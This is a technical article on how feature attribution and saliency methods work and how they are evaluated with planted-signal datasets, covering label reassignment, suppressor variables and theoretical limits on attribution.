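# Planted-Signal Datasets for Testing Feature Attribution and Saliency Methods

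## What attribution methods compute and why planted signals are used to test them

A feature attribution method scores each part of a model's input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by its importance to the model's output. For an image, the scores can be drawn as a heat map, called an attribution map or saliency map. Engineers use these maps to check whether a neural network makes its predictions for acceptable reasons. The methods are hard to test because nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary network. One remedy is to insert a known cue, or planted signal, into the data, train a model that has to use it, and check whether the map highlights the cue.

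*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre sends many more cancer cases and prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. The network can do well by using the timestamp, and its accuracy on further images from the same two places won't reveal the problem. An engineer who suspected the timestamp could erase it from some images and watch the prediction change, without needing a heat map. The heat map is useful when nobody suspects the timestamp, because it might highlight that corner. It is reasonable to expect this only if the method does not miss features that the model depends on.

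### The methods

Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class, and $x_i$ is one feature of the input $x$.

The simplest method takes the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network and kept its size:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

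For a colour image, each pixel in the map took the largest value among the three colour channels. The map shows sensitivity, meaning which pixels would have to change least to move the score most.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a linear estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, since a feature with weight $w_i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if zero stands for black, a black ball on a white background can never show up on the map, however much the classifier depends on it. A timestamp in black letters would also be missing from the map.

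SmoothGrad itself averages gradient maps over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The method averages gradients because the gradient of an image network can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues got good saliency maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. The averaged gradient measures average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image, rather than at a single point as the plain gradient does.

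Integrated gradients needs a baseline input $x'$, a reference that stands for missing information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a black image for vision models and an all-zero vector for text. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

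In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the unit's own input $a$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that the signal $R$ arriving from the layer above must be positive too:

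$$R^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}[a^{(l)} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{(l+1)} > 0]\;R^{(l+1)}$$

The result is no longer a true gradient. It highlights the parts of an image that raise a chosen neuron's activation and drops whatever lowers it along the way. The maps are sharp, but those for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph can be nearly the same.

That last observation comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, whose own method starts deep in the network, normally at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of small grids $A^k$, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $Z$ cells, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part:

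$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM shows which regions of an image hold patterns that raise the score of a given class. Its map is coarse. On the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so a small timestamp can appear only as a blur.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron $k$ splits its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed, which is its activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$ of the connection:

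$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. Each score is the credit assigned to a pixel through all the routes from it to the output. LRP is related to the gradient methods. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it reduces to gradient times input in a network of piecewise-linear units when bias terms are counted in the denominator.

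LIME ignores the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), grey out random subsets of them and record the model's output each time. They then fit a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs:

$$\min_g \;\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is the list of patches still present in it, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. They identify the few patches whose presence or absence best accounts for the model's behaviour near this image. A list of patches cannot explain some behaviours, such as labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro".

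SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the features. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. The attribution to feature $i$ is then

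$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the change in the expected output when the value of feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over every order of revealing the features. An exact calculation needs every subset of features, which is infeasible for images, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values from a sample of subsets. They use a regression like LIME's but with different weights, and usually assume for convenience that the features are independent.

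### The same function under different methods

A function of one variable is enough to show how far apart these definitions are. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. With a baseline of 0, three of the methods give these scores:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
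|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $x = 0.5$ the function has slope 1, and the methods differ only in scale. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign the variable zero attribution, although it is the only variable and it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

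When the timestamp has pushed the network's confidence close to its maximum, the input may lie on such a flat stretch, and the gradient at the timestamp would be near zero even though the timestamp determined the prediction. SmoothGrad would help only if its noise were large enough to reach inputs where the function still slopes.

Attribution methods can disagree about a function of two variables without either method failing. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which limits the result. The Shapley value, with absent features set to the baseline, gives each variable one half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

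Some researchers tried to justify attribution methods with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, and argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a certain set. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers four repaired versions. Even a perfect set of axioms would not show which pixels a given network uses. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that LIME has a related problem. Its inventors never said which features it should highlight, so the algorithm defines the thing it is supposed to measure.

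### Tests without a known answer

The most natural way to test a saliency map is to look at it. Smilkov and colleagues noted that no ground truth existed, inspected maps for 200 random images, and found that SmoothGrad's matched the object more closely than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes and compared these with the true boxes around objects. On the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM's box was wrong for 56.5 per cent of images, compared with 61.1 per cent for Simonyan's gradient maps.

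Such results measure plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what people expect. The engineer needs faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with what the model does. The two differ when something has gone wrong with the model. If the X-ray network depends on the timestamp in the corner of the image, the correct map marks that corner and looks broken to a radiologist, who would prefer a false map that covers the lungs. Expert opinion is not a safe substitute for a known answer either. Haufe and colleagues point out that models can use patterns that people have not yet discovered, and that people may adjust their judgement to wrong explanations they saw earlier.

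Deletion tests don't rely on human judgment. The tester removes or scrambles the features with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the model's output falls. A large fall counts in favour of the method. But an image with scrambled pixels is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may fall for that reason alone.

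Redundant features cause a different error, even on ordinary data. Suppose the model computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$, and both inputs are 1. Deleting $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, so the test gives $x_1$ no credit. Deleting $x_2$ next drops the output to 0, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Deleting $x_2$ first would reverse the result. Zhou and colleagues use this example to show that removing features one after another misjudges features that can substitute for each other. Trying every possible subset of deletions would fix this, but that is the Shapley calculation, so the test would favour SHAP by construction.

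Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, addresses the problem that deleting features produces strange inputs. The tester deletes the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Inputs with deleted features are no longer unfamiliar to the new model, because it was trained on them, but it may use different features from the original. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that uses only $x_1$ when $x_2$ would have served equally well. An attribution method correctly identifies $x_1$, the tester deletes it, the retrained network uses $x_2$ instead, and accuracy does not change. The test then rejects a correct attribution. ROAR measures whether the data still contain enough information without the deleted features, which is useful to know but is a poor guide to what the original network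 used.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more modest check, which compares the maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones. If a map hardly changes, it cannot reflect much of what the network learned, which is a serious flaw in the method. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. For example, a method that computed perfect scores and then flipped the map left to right would pass, even though it would always put the timestamp in the wrong corner.

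Adding more metrics has not solved the problem. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted over 400 metrics. They also cite several studies that found many of the common ones unstable from one experiment to the next, and they attribute this instability largely to the lack of any outside reference.

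### The logic of planting a signal

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that when an attribution map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the attribution method, with a model that relies on features it shouldn't, or with the data that the tester altered. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these causes. A planted signal avoids this problem by fixing in advance what the model must use.

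To plant a cue in the X-rays using Zhou and colleagues' method, the experimenter first takes images without a watermark, gives them new labels at random, and then prints a watermark on every image whose new label is "cancer". The random labels matter as much as the watermark because they ensure that nothing in the original images predicts the new label.

The next step is to check that the trained model relies on the watermark. Because the labels are random, a classifier that ignores the watermark would be right only half the time on average, so accuracy far above 50% on a large set of new images shows that the model uses the watermark.

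The experimenter waits until this point to compute the attribution map and compare it with the known location of the cue, for instance by measuring the share of the total score that falls there. If most of the score falls elsewhere, the attribution method is at fault. The network could not have found something in the lungs that doctors overlook, because the lungs carried no information about the label.

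Shrikumar and colleagues had already run a small test of this kind in 2016, on artificial DNA. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and planted two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Positive sequences contained both patterns, and negative sequences contained only one of them, once or twice, so a network had to detect both to do well. Their network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). Gradient times input missed the GATA pattern. DeepLIFT, the method they were proposing, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and it gave large scores to both patterns.

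## Two meanings of a correct attribution

The timestamp on the X-rays predicts the cancer label in the training images, and the trained network's output depends on it. A benchmark can use either property to define the right answer. Data-generating ground truth consists of the features that are statistically related to the label in the process that produced the data. The timestamp counts, even without a medically sensible link to cancer, because that process included a cancer centre that prints timestamps. Model-reliance ground truth consists of the features that the trained model's output depends on, whether or not they are related to the label.

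The two definitions give the same answer for the timestamp but not for every feature. A network can ignore a feature that predicts the label, for instance because another feature carries the same information. It can also depend on a feature that has no relation to the label. For some data even the best possible model does this, so it is not necessarily a training error.

### Suppressor variables

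Statisticians call a feature of this kind a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it can correct each reading for the patient's age.

Their first worked example has two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

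The label $Y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Since $X_2$ contains nothing but noise, a classifier that sees only $X_2$ is right half the time. But $X_2$ helps to estimate the noise in $X_1$, because the best guess of $H_1$ is $(c s_1/s_2)X_2$. The optimal classifier subtracts that guess and predicts class 1 when the result is positive:

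$$f(x) = \alpha\Big(x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The optimal weight on $X_2$ is $-\alpha c s_1/s_2$, where $\alpha$ only scales the two weights to a standard length. This weight is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 on $X_1$ and $-0.71$ on $X_2$, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Using both features instead of $X_1$ alone raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87 per cent to about 97 per cent.

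For a second, simpler example, let $X_2$ be independent of the label $Y$ and let $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ then recovers $Y$ exactly. Take a case with $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, so that $X_1 = -2$. For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it gives $-2$ to $X_1$ and $3$ to $X_2$, which sum to the output of 1. Someone who read these scores in the usual way would conclude that $X_2$ was evidence for the positive class and $X_1$ was evidence against it, even though $X_2$ is independent of $Y$.

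The score of 3 is an error by the data-generating standard. The other standard compares each score with the fall in output when that feature alone is set to zero. Setting $X_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to $-2$, a fall of 3. Setting $X_1$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, which counts as a fall of $-2$. The integrated gradients scores equal these two falls, so both are correct by this standard.

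### The argument for requiring association with the label

Haufe and colleagues think that an attribution method should not highlight $X_2$. Their criterion, the Statistical Association Property, applies to the score $e_j$ that a method gives to a single feature:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

This condition requires only that a method not give a clearly non-zero score to a feature unrelated to the label. The method does not have to find every feature that is related to the label, so it can leave out one that the model ignores.

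They defend this as a necessary condition by pointing to how people use attributions. Some want to discover new associations, such as genes linked to a disease, and a highlighted suppressor would lead them to study a gene with no such link. Others want to know what to change to get a different outcome, and changing a suppressor does not affect the label. People also use attributions to check models. Sex might get a high score in a hiring model because the model uses it to remove an irrelevant difference from some other measurement. An engineer who took that score as a sign of discrimination and deleted the column could make the model worse, as deleting $X_2$ would in the first example.

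Most well-known methods violate the property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives each method's output for the optimal classifier from the first example. The table gives the scores for the suppressor, with $k = c s_1/s_2$. Permutation importance is the rise in squared error after shuffling a feature's values across examples, and pixel flipping is here the rise after setting the feature's weight to zero.

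| Method | Score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $-\alpha k$ |
| LIME | approximately proportional to $-\alpha k$ |
| SHAP, features assumed independent | $-\alpha k\,x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $x'$ | $-\alpha k\,(x_2 - x'_2)$ |
| Permutation importance | $2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Pixel flipping | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Pattern, PatternAttribution | 0 |

The entry for integrated gradients follows from the method's definition. Wilming and colleagues give a different formula, with squared feature values, but the correct formula leads to the same conclusion. LRP and guided backpropagation also fail, as does a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between the features. That version's score for $X_2$ also changes with the value of $X_1$.

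Pixel flipping and other deletion tests reward any method that highlights the suppressor, because deleting it makes the classifier worse. Researchers who use such tests to measure faithfulness have chosen the model-reliance standard, whether they meant to or not.

The methods that pass use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the first example the two contributions cancel:

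$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, f(X)) = \alpha\Big(c\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2\Big) = 0$$

PatternAttribution multiplies each feature's weight by its pattern, so a pattern of zero gives a score of zero. Shapley values can also pass if the payoff is $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the model explains, and the investigator computes it from the one trained model. They fail if the investigator trains a new model for every subset of features, because adding $X_2$ improves the prediction. These results are for a linear model. Haufe and colleagues report that two recent methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to non-linear models under stated conditions.

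### A benchmark built on suppressors

The same group had tested the idea on small images before they worked out the formulas. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label controlled two blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor, independent of the label, controlled two more, in the upper left and the upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the label, but a classifier could use it to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left. Correlated noise covered the whole image.

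The researchers trained linear classifiers and counted only the pixels of the two label blobs as correct. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each method's scores separated those pixels from the rest. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, Pattern, PatternAttribution and two related methods came close to a perfect score. SHAP and LRP were in the middle. LIME and permutation importance leveled off at about 0.6, little better than guessing. LRP and permutation importance gave much more weight to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only the signal.

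Pattern had a large advantage here because it estimates the signal pattern from the data, and the researchers used the signal pattern as the answer key. If they had used model reliance instead, the plain gradient would have been perfect by construction, because a linear classifier's output responds to each pixel in proportion to its weight. Pattern would have scored lower for leaving out the upper right corner. PatternAttribution was also among the winners, but its maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain, so they probably reflect the dataset more than any one prediction.

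Planted-signal datasets can contain suppressors by accident. Suppose the timestamp on an X-ray is semi-transparent, so that each of its pixels mixes ink with the tissue underneath. The surrounding tissue has no relation to the randomly assigned label, but a network could use it to estimate what lies under the ink and detect the timestamp more accurately. The pixels just outside the timestamp would then be suppressors. A map that highlights them would be wrong by the data-generating standard, but it might correctly describe what the network uses. *XAI-TRIS*, a later set of non-linear image benchmarks, found a pattern consistent with this explanation. Methods located the signal less well on backgrounds where neighbouring pixels resemble each other than on white noise. An opaque mark would avoid most of the problem, because its pixels contain no tissue to subtract.

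### The argument for reporting whatever moves the output

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of ground truth and choose the second. In their view, an explanation should identify whatever drives the prediction, even an accidental or unwelcome correlation. Their benchmark removes one component of the input at a time and treats the resulting drop in the output as that component's true importance. They adopted this procedure from earlier work on synthetic bird images.

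This standard is attractive to anyone who wants to find faults in a model. If a clinic enters the wrong age for a patient, the blood pressure model will make a worse prediction, even though age is unrelated to the disease. An attribution method that gave age a score of zero would hide this weakness.

"Depends on" also has two meanings. In the second example, the function $x_1 + x_2$ depends on $x_2$ in the sense that changing $x_2$ changes the output. But on real data the output always equals $Y$, which is independent of $X_2$, so the model's outputs are statistically unrelated to $X_2$. The same is true in the first example, because subtracting the noise leaves an output that is independent of $X_2$.

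The tester has to change $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed to reveal the dependence. If $Y$ can only be $-1$ or $1$, every pair that can occur adds up to $-1$ or $1$. The pair $(-2, 0)$ from the deletion test adds up to $-2$, so it could never occur. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recognise the general danger of creating strange inputs, and build synthetic data in which they can remove a component without doing so. That is impossible here, because any change to $X_2$ alone either breaks the relation between the features or implies a different label.

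Haufe and colleagues go further and write that intervening on $X_2$ in this example would not affect the model's output. That is true only if the change carries through to $X_1$. If $X_2$ rises from 3 to 4 at its source, $X_1$ falls from $-2$ to $-3$ and the output stays at 1. Changing only the 3 to a 4 in the data file raises the output to 2. Nearly all attribution methods and deletion tests deal with the second kind of change, but a doctor who asks whether older patients get higher risk scores is asking about the first.

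The Statistical Association Property has its own limitation because it applies to features one at a time. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone is unrelated to the label, so a method that highlights either one violates the property, even though the two together determine the label. Pattern gives both coins a score of zero for the same reason. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers single features and that settings with interactions need further work. For a dataset with a planted combination of cues, the property would have to apply to the combination.

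Haufe and colleagues also concede that a "correct explanation" can have several meanings. One of their examples is a developer who wants to remove unused inputs and therefore needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. The property therefore can't be a necessary condition for every purpose. It is a good requirement for scientific discovery and for any claim about the world that rests on an attribution map. Model reliance is the better standard for an engineer who wants to know whether a network uses the timestamp, as long as the tester specifies which change to the input defines reliance.

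### Limits on what attributions can reveal

Even if a correct attribution is defined by model reliance, an attribution method may be unable to meet that standard. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing at some simple questions about a model, such as whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased a little.

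The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. For completeness, the baseline output is averaged if there are several baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

There are two further assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

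The user sees only the scores and has to decide between two behaviours, say rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model in the class. The result is

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1.

The proof needs only a model that depends on a single feature. By linearity the other features don't matter, and by completeness the score must equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. That difference does not depend on the slope at the input. Suppose the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the question concerns values between 1.5 and 2.5. A function that rises through that interval, one that falls, and one that is flat can all equal zero at both 2 and 0, in which case each gets a score of zero. Bending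 any of them near 0 could change its score to any number without affecting its behaviour near 2. For example, integrated gradients gives the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, discussed earlier, a score of 1 at $x = 2$, where small changes to $x$ have no effect.

A worst-case theorem does not rule out better results on networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and compared the effect with the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result is less damaging to these methods than it looks, because each feature was a single pixel, and changing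 one pixel slightly is very different from removing a whole timestamp.

The theorem does not apply to some questions. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. A tester can also skip attribution and query the model many times with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a smooth model is sensitive to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method does not scale to large regions without further assumptions about the model.

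Integrated gradients can also answer the question in a planted-signal test if the baseline is the same X-ray without its timestamp. Every pixel outside the timestamp then equals its baseline value and gets a score of zero. By completeness, the scores inside the timestamp add up to the change in output that the timestamp causes, which is what the engineer wants to know. However, only someone who already knows about the timestamp can choose this baseline, and that person could instead run the network on the X-ray with and without the timestamp and compare the outputs. An ordinary black baseline requires no such knowledge, but it does not guarantee that the scores will isolate the timestamp's effect.

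A more recent paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a machine-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (deciding every pair) at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. If one model depends mainly on the first of two correlated features and another mainly on the second, a faithful ranking has to change between the models, so a stable ranking must be wrong about at least one of them.

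Planting a single cue under random labels removes most of this competition, because nothing else in the image predicts the label. Parts of the cue can still compete with each other, however. The pixels of a timestamp always appear together, so one network may depend on its first digit and another on its last, with equal accuracy. A faithful attribution method would highlight different pixels for the two networks, and a tester who expected it to highlight the whole timestamp would give both maps a lower score.

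## Making sure that the model uses the planted signal

A tester has to know that the network uses the planted timestamp before comparing an attribution map with the timestamp's location. *OpenXAI* (2022) points out that a perfect correlation between the timestamp and the label does not guarantee this. Suppose every cancer X-ray has a timestamp and no other X-ray does, but the tumours are also easy to see. A network can reach full accuracy from the tumours alone, without using the timestamp. A tester who assumed otherwise would penalise a map for correctly leaving the timestamp unhighlighted.

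Networks can rely almost entirely on one cue even when others predict the class equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on simple objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on objects that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. All three types followed colour almost every time. For two of them, accuracy on every other cue was 33.3 per cent, which is chance with three classes. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the class, the networks turned to scale. If a tester had planted shape as the signal and assumed that the networks used it because it correlated with the class, the ground truth for judging attributions would have been wrong.

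Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that a network's reliance on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature as well as on how well the feature predicts the label, so it may rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Different networks may also rely on different features. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested ten surface patterns that predicted the label in a dataset of sentence pairs. They confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of them and the closely related RoBERTa on six.

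### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original features worse at predicting the label. For each image in a two-class dataset, they keep the label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark according to the new label, as before. They treat the test images the same way. The random labels described earlier are one setting of $r$.

A network that ignores the watermark can do no better than recognise every original label perfectly. If it reports that label, it is right with probability $r$. If it reports the opposite, it is right with probability $1-r$. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

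$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.7$, even a perfect radiologist who ignored the watermarks would score about 70 per cent. A network with higher expected accuracy must be using the watermark.

For more than two classes, the experimenter chooses a table $R$, in which $R_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ gets the new label $j$. The bound is the largest entry in the table. For example, if there are three classes and each image has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its label and a 20 per cent chance of getting each of the other two, the bound is 60 per cent.

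A network could exceed the bound by luck on a finite test set. If it ignores the cue, the probability that it scores $p$ or better on $N$ images is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested each of their networks on 200 bird photographs. With $r = 0.7$, a network that ignored the cue would get at most 140 right on average, and its chance of getting 160 or more is about 0.0009. An accuracy of 80 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the network uses the cue. With $r = 0.9$, a network that ignored the cue would have a chance of about 0.008 of reaching 95 per cent. This is less reassuring if the experimenter trains many networks, because nearly one in 100 that ignored the cue would be expected to reach 95 per cent.

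*AttributionLab* (2023) objects that planting a correlation does not guarantee that the network will use it, and cites Zhou and colleagues' work as an example. This is true of correlation alone, but the objection does not apply to a network that has clearly exceeded the bound. Reassigning labels does not guarantee that a network will learn, however. Even with $r = 0.5$, only 70 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' training runs reached an accuracy above 95 per cent, and they scored the attribution maps only for those runs.

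### Why the value of r matters

A network that beats the bound must use the watermark, but it may use other features too. If $r = 0.7$ and the network is right 95 per cent of the time, about 30 of every 100 images have flipped labels, and the network must get at least 25 of these right. If the original features clearly show the original class, the watermark must have overridden them on those 25. On the other 70 images, the watermark and the original features indicate the same class, so we can't tell from accuracy which one the network used.

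Only $r = 0.5$ removes this ambiguity, because the labels are then fully random and the watermark is the only useful signal. At $r = 0.3$ the original features are as informative as at $r = 0.7$, since a network can learn the reversed relationship between features and labels.

An experimenter who builds images from scratch can get the same result without changing any labels. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of six kinds of geometric shape drawn over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds come from the same distribution for all six classes, so a network can identify the class only from the shape.

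When $r$ is above 0.5, it is not obvious how much of the attribution should go to the cue. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to set a minimum. They treat the cue $M$ and the original features $O$ as two players, and the payoff $a$ is the network's accuracy when only some of the information is available. The cue's value is its average contribution over the two possible orders:

$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

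The value of the original features, $v(O)$, has the same form with $M$ and $O$ exchanged. With no information the accuracy is $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$, and with everything it is $p$. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the cue alone gives full accuracy, so $a(M) = p$. Substituting these gives

$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[2p - 0.5 - a(O)\big], \qquad v(O) = \tfrac12\big[a(O) - 0.5\big]$$

The two values add up to $p - 0.5$. Label reassignment guarantees that $a(O)$ is at most $r$, and dividing $v(M)$ by the total then gives the smallest share the cue can have:

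$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M) + v(O)} \;\ge\; \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.7$, the minimum is $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. The table gives the minimum for other values of $r$ at the same accuracy.

| r | Highest expected accuracy without the cue | Smallest share for the cue at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.67 |
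| 0.9 | 90% | 0.56 |

The argument here relies heavily on the assumption that $a(M) = p$. Zhou and colleagues define $a(M)$ by a thought experiment in which the network cannot tell apart any two images with the same cue. They do not measure it by blacking out the rest of the image, because that would create an out-of-distribution input. In the thought experiment, they compare the network's prediction for one image with the label of another image that has the same cue. Because the cue determines the label, both images have the same label, and accuracy does not fall.

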